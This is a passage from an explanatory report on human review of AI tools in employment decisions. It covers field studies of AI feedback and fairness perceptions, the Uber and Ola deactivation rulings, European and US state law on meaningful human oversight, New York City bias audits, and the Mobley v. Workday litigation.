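Zara then gave its managers clearer feedback on the revenue their decisions had earned, and those who had overridden the tool most often began to follow it more. In one respect, this is better evidence for feedback than the laboratory experiments, because the managers were doing their own jobs. But following the tool more doesn't by itself show that their decisions earned more revenue.

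### Feedback from an AI

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the strongest study of appraisal, a field experiment at a large Asian financial company. The company's 265 recently hired call-centre employees each made 100 calls a day to collect overdue loan payments. Every day, an AI system or one of six experienced managers assessed five of each employee's calls, and the employee got an email listing mistakes and suggesting better wording.

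Whether an AI produced the feedback and whether employees believed that it did are separate questions, so the company randomised both. Some employees with AI feedback heard that it came from a manager, and some with a manager's feedback heard that it came from the AI. The managers didn't know which label their feedback would carry. Over the month, employees collected these average amounts per day, in local currency:

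| Who produced the feedback | Employees thought it came from an AI | Employees thought it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received feedback from an AI collected 12.9% more than those who received it from managers. Employees who thought an AI had assessed them collected 5.4% less than those who thought a manager had.

An employer can get the full benefit of the AI only by lying about the source of the feedback. The fair comparison is between correctly labelled AI feedback (11,212) and correctly labelled manager feedback (10,489). The gain is about 7%, which is still useful but roughly half the headline figure.

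The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with about 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions per mistake. Tong and colleagues treat this as higher quality. A longer list isn't necessarily better, although the system's error rate in a pilot was below 1%. They also found that more first-week mistakes had disappeared by the fourth week among employees who received AI feedback. But whoever produced the feedback also counted the mistakes, and the AI had listed more to begin with, so the money collected is a sounder measure.

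In a survey afterwards, employees who believed that an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. These attitudes might explain why they did worse, but the company couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the experiment didn't test this. The label had a clear effect on employees who had been there for up to three months, but no detectable effect on those who had been there for four months or more. Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to veteran employees and human feedback to novices. That goes well beyond their evidence, because nobody in the experiment had been there for more than seven months.

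In the main analysis, the source of the feedback and a few facts about each employee, including the previous month's collections, account for 96% of the variation in how much employees collected. One would expect luck to matter more in debt collection, so repeating the study at another company would be valuable.

Even if the figures hold up exactly, the experiment tested coaching, not appraisal in the usual sense, because the human-resources department kept all decisions on promotion, demotion and dismissal. Employees might react very differently to a list of 24 mistakes if it also determined their pay. The experiment also didn't include managers who saw the AI's assessment before writing their own, which is how many employers would use such a tool. It therefore shows that the AI coached better than managers did, but not whether the two together would have done better still.

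### When software closes an account

Ride-hailing drivers can lose their work when the company closes their account, which is known as *deactivation*. Drivers for Uber and Ola took the companies to court in Amsterdam over deactivations and automated deductions from their pay. They relied on European data-protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal for alleged fraud. It said that software flagged the suspicious activity, but that staff in its risk team then investigated and two of them had to agree before closing an account. A district court accepted in 2021 that this was human decision-making. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown what knowledge and qualifications the staff had, and the staff hadn't spoken to the drivers. It concluded that their part in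 the decision was little more than symbolic.

In Ola's case, the district court found that software had imposed some deductions from drivers' earnings without human involvement. The drivers had sought information about how the companies made these decisions, so the rulings don't establish that the fraud allegations were false. The rulings also depended on what the companies could prove about a few individuals, so they don't show how often human review is only a formality elsewhere.

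The Uber ruling also shows that a second reviewer may add little when both reviewers read the same fraud alert. A driver might have a simple explanation, such as a phone that reported the wrong location, and neither reviewer would hear it.

Constant monitoring makes a hearing more important. An applicant goes through a screening tool once per application, whereas an employee may go through a monitoring tool hundreds of times. In an invented example, software checks 10,000 drivers every week, 50 of whom are cheating. It catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest drivers, so each week it flags 45 cheats and about 100 honest drivers. More than two-thirds of the alerts are wrong, even though the software judges about 99% of drivers correctly. If the false alerts fell at random, an honest driver would have a 41% chance of getting at least one in a year (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41).

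If a reviewer confirmed every alert, about 100 honest drivers would lose their work in the first week. Overturning every alert would usually be right, but it would let all the cheats carry on. The reviewer needs evidence that separates the two groups, and the driver's own explanation is an obvious source. The company could suspend payment on a disputed trip while it checks, instead of closing the driver's account first. The European directive on platform work now sets specific rules for such decisions.

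### What workers consider fair

Employees seem to object less to software that organises their work than to software that judges them. In Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), 228 online participants read about a decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two equally fair for assigning tasks and setting schedules, but rated the algorithm less fair for hiring people and evaluating their work. The participants only read short descriptions, so employees who have lost a weekend to an automated rota might consider algorithmic scheduling less fair than they did.

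Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, offer a reason for the objection. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and another experiment with 1,654 people in a real organisation, participants judged decisions about staff less fair when an algorithm made them, even when the decisions were identical. They assumed the algorithm had reduced people to numbers and left out their circumstances. This is a reasonable worry about many monitoring tools, but the experiments measured how fair the decisions seemed, not how accurate they were.

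A human supervisor may not be enough to remove that worry. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the algorithm, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. Loan decisions differ from workplace decisions, partly because borrowers don't deal with their lender every day. But the finding fits the Uber case, where human reviewers were involved but did not talk with the drivers.

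### Which hiring results hold up at work

| Result from hiring | Stock and scheduling | Appraisal | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides do more harm than good on average | Reproduced for removing products, but reversed when merchants corrected forecasts; no experiment on rotas | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reviewers help when they know something the software doesn't | Supported for new products | Not tested | Not tested; the Uber ruling shows reviewers who hadn't heard the drivers |
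| Feedback on results changes how far people follow the AI | Supported at Zara | Not tested on reviewers | Not tested |
| The AI can do part of the work better than people | Mixed, depending on the product | Supported for coaching new call-centre staff | Not tested |
| Reviewers follow a biased AI when candidates look alike | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The gap in the last row is the most worrying. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed a biased AI when candidates were about equally good, and a manager choosing whom to dismiss from a team of similar performers faces much the same choice. Knowing the people might make the manager more likely to notice that the AI's ranking is unfair, or it might give the manager a reason to accept it. None of these studies measured which happens.

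## Who is responsible when a shared decision goes wrong?

Suppose the call-centre worker whose faulty headset made her look idle loses her job. The manager who signed the dismissal trusted the software. The employer blames the manager, who made the final decision. The vendor says its customers make the decisions, and the developer of the underlying model points out that its terms require human review. The employer is usually legally responsible for the dismissal, and new rules in Europe and the United States specify what its human reviewer must do. But none of the rules described here requires the employer to show that review improves its decisions.

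Workday, a large HR software vendor, gave this kind of reply when job applicants sued it over its screening tools. A spokesperson said that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Each party's account can be true but incomplete. The manager did sign the letter, and the vendor had no way of knowing about the headset, but the worker still needs someone who can investigate and reverse the decision.

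### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, but the pilots made them in a situation that other people had designed. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

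A recruiter can end up in a similar position. Suppose an employer names her as the final decision-maker on 1,000 applications and gives her two minutes for each. At the rates in the earlier example, she would miss 120 of the tool's 150 errors. She would be the named decision-maker for all 120, although she had little chance of finding them.

Elish worked from a few famous accidents, so her cases don't show how often this happens in offices. Discrimination and data-protection laws also mostly target organisations, so a recruiter is more likely to face a reprimand than a lawsuit. Not every reviewer who gets blamed is a crumple zone. If a nurse's licence was on page two, and the recruiter had ten minutes but didn't turn the page, the recruiter is responsible for the mistake. If the screen never showed page two, whoever designed or configured the screen is responsible. If the employer had set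 a target of 30 cases an hour, the employer is mainly responsible.

### Can a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that a rule requiring a reviewer can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

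Requiring human review does harm when it leaves the public with a faulty tool that an agency might otherwise have rejected. Critics call the tool inaccurate or unfair, the agency promises that a person will check every decision, and the objections lose their force. The reviewer then misses the tool's errors, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer for them.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

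For an employer with the 85% accurate tool, the evidence would have to show, among other things, whether more than half of its reviewers' overrides are right. Few employers learn the results of enough overrides to know, so a small company might have to rely on errors planted to test its reviewers or on results pooled with other employers. Without either, it has no basis for treating its reviewer as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

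Public approval is harder to apply to a private company than to government, because a company doesn't answer to voters. A works council, a union or a regulator could partly fill the voters' role, but applicants usually have no representative in any of them.

Green's criticism applies most when an employer would drop the tool if it had no reviewer, because the promise of review has then let a bad tool into use. If the employer would instead run the tool unsupervised, even a mediocre reviewer may be an improvement, which is roughly the view of Corrêa and colleagues. Many employers facing thousands of applications would probably run the tool unsupervised, but a tool that rejects people unlawfully shouldn't be used with or without a reviewer.

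### What a named person is still for

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A rejected applicant needs someone who can explain the decision, hear a fact the software missed and reopen the case. A person who is responsible for the decision also has a reason to ask awkward questions about the tool before the company buys it.

This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to approve every decision in advance. The loan study by Yurrita and colleagues and the Uber ruling both suggest that people need to be able to reach someone afterwards who has the power to change the result.

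Reviewing only appeals also takes much less time than reviewing every rejection. If 12 of the 900 rejected applicants appeal, reviewing their cases for ten minutes each takes two hours, compared with 150 hours for all 900. But applicants who don't know that software misread their CV have no reason to appeal, so the employer has to tell people that it used the software and check a random sample of the cases that nobody appeals.

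The employer should name more than one person as responsible. A recruiter can answer for how she used the evidence she had. Whoever bought the AI tool and can switch it off should answer for its error rate.

### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

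Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection regulators, an employer cannot use the word "solely" to avoid the right just by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approves 900 rejections with one click would almost certainly not meet these requirements.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice addressed another way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything.

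The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor's score. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below the vendor's cut-off, the vendor may legally be the one making the decisions. But the case concerned credit, and the court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The duties attached to high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

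Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
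- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants that it is using one on them. Another article gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

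These duties cover much of what effective oversight requires, including the power to intervene. They don't cover how much time a reviewer gets, which may matter as much as training. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, judging by the experiments in which warnings made no clear difference. The Act requires effective oversight, but employers don't have to measure whether their reviewers make decisions more accurate or fairer. For employment tools, providers generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

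The directive on platform work is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

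The directive also protects the reviewers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them authority to override automated decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for using it. These protections directly address the crumple-zone problem and managers who discourage overrides, as happened in the Polish job centres. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or stop using it. This requirement comes closer to Green's proposal than anything in the AI Act's rules for ordinary employers, although the evaluation happens when the system is already in use.

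### Three American states, three different demands

The United States has no federal statute specifically on automated employment decisions, so states have written their own. California's governor signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's original AI act, which had not yet taken effect. Connecticut's law is the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026).

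| | California | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Decisions from 1 July 2027 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |
| Employment decisions covered | Discipline and dismissal | Hiring, pay, dismissal and others | Hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and others |
| Main trigger | The employer "primarily relies" on the output | The output "materially influences" the decision | The output is a "substantial factor" in the decision |
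| What a person must do | Corroborate the output before the employer uses it | Review the decision if someone asks after a bad outcome | Nothing |
| When the employer must tell people | With the decision | Before using the tool, and within 30 days of a bad outcome | Before the decision |
| Who enforces it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California bans employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one *primarily* must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and the worker can ask for a description of the data used about them.

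A weakness of the corroboration duty is that the person checking an output may use the data that produced it instead of witness interviews, personnel files or samples of work. In the headset example, a manager could corroborate a false accusation by checking the score against the same faulty log. The act would bar the employer from using the score if the manager realised that the log was wrong, but the manager has no duty to ask the worker. An employer that wants real corroboration should require at least one source that doesn't come from the same record.

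The act doesn't define "primarily relies", a gap that business groups raised before it passed, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026). The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) saw the same problem in a vetoed 2025 bill, which didn't clearly distinguish relying solely on a system from relying primarily on it. Suppose software flags a worker, and a manager reads his file for five minutes and then dismisses him. The software started the process and supplied most of the evidence, but the manager can say that they relied primarily on the file.

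The burden of proof makes that argument risky. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the act. A dated note that the manager wrote before seeing the score would help. Persuading a court would be harder if the manager first looked into the worker because of an alert.

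The penalty is only $500 per violation. An employer that wrongly dismissed 20 people might owe $10,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, though prosecutors can also seek damages and court orders. The act doesn't cover hiring. Legal 500 notes that California's separate privacy rules do cover employment decisions, and that businesses subject to them must, among other requirements, give notice before use and a right to opt out by 1 January 2027.

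Colorado has the most detailed definition of a good reviewer. "Meaningful human review" requires someone who has authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the relevant primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the tool's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced the result. The developer must supply instructions for this review and tell employers about important updates, which would help reviewers change habits that an update can make outdated.

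But Colorado gives people this review only if they ask for it after a bad outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the duty. Agreement rates alone can't prove that a reviewer doesn't default to the tool's output. An assessment the reviewer wrote before seeing that output would be better evidence.

The act also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they don't produce a score or another inference that materially influences the decision. This seems sensible for a tool that tidies up notes, but the exemption may also cover tools that influence decisions as much as a score does. For example, an AI interview summary can leave out a candidate's best answer, and a hiring manager who doesn't open the transcript won't notice.

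Colorado addresses blame more directly than the other two states. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, courts must divide liability between the developer and the employer according to how much each was at fault. For example, if a court awarded $100,000 and found the employer 70% at fault, the employer would owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. A contract can't make one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts, except that a developer keeps some protection if the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

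The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. So if a recruiter improvises a percentage match with a general-purpose chatbot, the employer would probably be responsible. People can't sue under the new act, but they keep their existing right to sue for discrimination. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

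Connecticut's employment provisions mainly require disclosure. Before making a decision about someone, the employer must tell them in writing that it has deployed a tool, what the tool is for, and which categories of personal data it will analyse. The developer can agree by contract to take over this duty. The sections on employment tools give people no right to opt out or to have a human review the decision, although Legal 500 describes the law as giving people "opt-out-style rights".

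Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has also barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination complaint by pointing out that they used an automated tool. But a court or the state's human rights commission may consider how well and how recently the employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test their tools, though the test results alone don't decide the case.

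### Auditing the tool instead of the reviewer

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city, but the law places no requirements on the reviewer.

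The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 12% of men and 8% of women, the ratio for women is 8/12, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers or whether a recruiter improves the tool's choices.

The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that it has nothing to audit because its recruiters give the score less weight. This is close to what Green warned about, since naming a human decision-maker can mean that the law no longer covers the tool.

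Few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules, or might have hidden the audit.

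A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that New York City was doing little to find violations. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. Applicants rarely know which software rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints was likely to miss most violations.

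### Can applicants sue the vendor?

This leaves open whether a vendor can be liable under ordinary discrimination law for its customers' decisions. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main US case on the question. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

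According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but it let him try again. His new complaint argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed that claim to proceed.

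The court reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional task such as hiring to another company. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that an agent given such a task can be liable in its own right. Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers let Workday's tools reject candidates or move them forward. The ruling doesn't release employers, so an applicant might be able to sue both the employer and the agent. The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intention.

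In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that the policy's effect on people over 40 was a question common to all of them. The certification is preliminary, and the legal standard at this stage is low, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Workday can ask the court to reconsider after both sides exchange evidence.

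The case could be very large. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court that employers using its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That number doesn't show how many people were involved or how many of the rejections came from AI. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), the firms representing Mobley.

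On 22 June 2026, the court rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to end the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's discrimination law and federal disability law can go ahead, including the argument that gaps in a work history can stand in for disability. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

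Workday had argued that California law shouldn't apply to people outside the state who were seeking jobs outside it. But the applicants claimed that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters, so the scores and rejections came from there. The court found this claim sufficient at this stage, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. A vendor based in California might therefore have to defend itself under California law when a Texas employer rejects an applicant in Texas.

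These procedural rulings determine which claims can continue, not whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The agency ruling does not bind other courts, though other judges may find it persuasive.

If the case reaches trial, Workday's statement that customers control their hiring will need evidence, starting with records of how often employers interviewed people whom the tools had scored badly. Employers had real control if their recruiters regularly opened those applications and advanced some of them, but if recruiters almost never did, the vendor's tools were in practice making the first round of rejections.

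Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order doesn't stop private lawsuits like Mobley's, so applicants and state officials now have a larger role in testing whether these tools discriminate.

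### Who should do what

Each task should go to whoever has the information and the power to do it. A vendor can test its model on data from many employers, but it can't know whether one employer's recruiters have enough time to review the results. A reviewer can spot a missing licence, but she can't tell from her own cases that the tool favours men. The employer still has to decide what counts as a good worker, even if it buys software and advice.

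The contract should give the employer the vendor's test results by group, notice before any update and access to the logs. It should also state which decisions the employer will use the tool for, because the vendor needs to know. Without these terms, each company may discover after a complaint that it was relying on the other.

The table covers only the laws discussed above, and many of the legal duties apply only in certain places or from 2027.

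| Task | Who should do it | What law requires | What is only good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the tool | Developer, then employer, with an auditor for an independent check | EU: the developer must test high-risk tools from December 2027. New York City: an independent auditor must test covered tools for bias every year | The employer tests the tool on its own applicants, both alone and with its reviewers |
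| Setting criteria | Employer | Discrimination law limits which criteria an employer can use | The employer writes down the criteria and their weights before the tool runs |
| Reviewing | Reviewer, with time and authority from the employer | EU: competent, trained reviewers with authority, from December 2027. California: corroboration before some dismissals and disciplinary decisions, from July 2027. Colorado: review on request, from January 2027 | The employer shows that review improves decisions, and sets a minimum time per case |
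| Logging | Developer builds the log, employer keeps it, reviewer adds reasons | EU: at least six months for the tool's logs, from December 2027. Colorado: at least three years for compliance records | The log includes the reviewer's first judgement and whether they had seen the score |
| Answering appeals | Employer, through someone who didn't make the first decision | EU: a right to contest decisions under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, and a reply within two weeks for platform workers. Colorado: reconsideration on request, where commercially reasonable | The second person judges the case without seeing the first verdict, and the employer rechecks similar cases |
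| Stopping use | Employer, after warnings from reviewers, the developer or an auditor | EU: the employer must suspend a high-risk tool that it has reason to think poses a risk, from December 2027. California: no use of output that a person couldn't corroborate, in decisions covered by the act | The employer sets an error rate in advance at which it will stop, and lets reviewers pause the tool |
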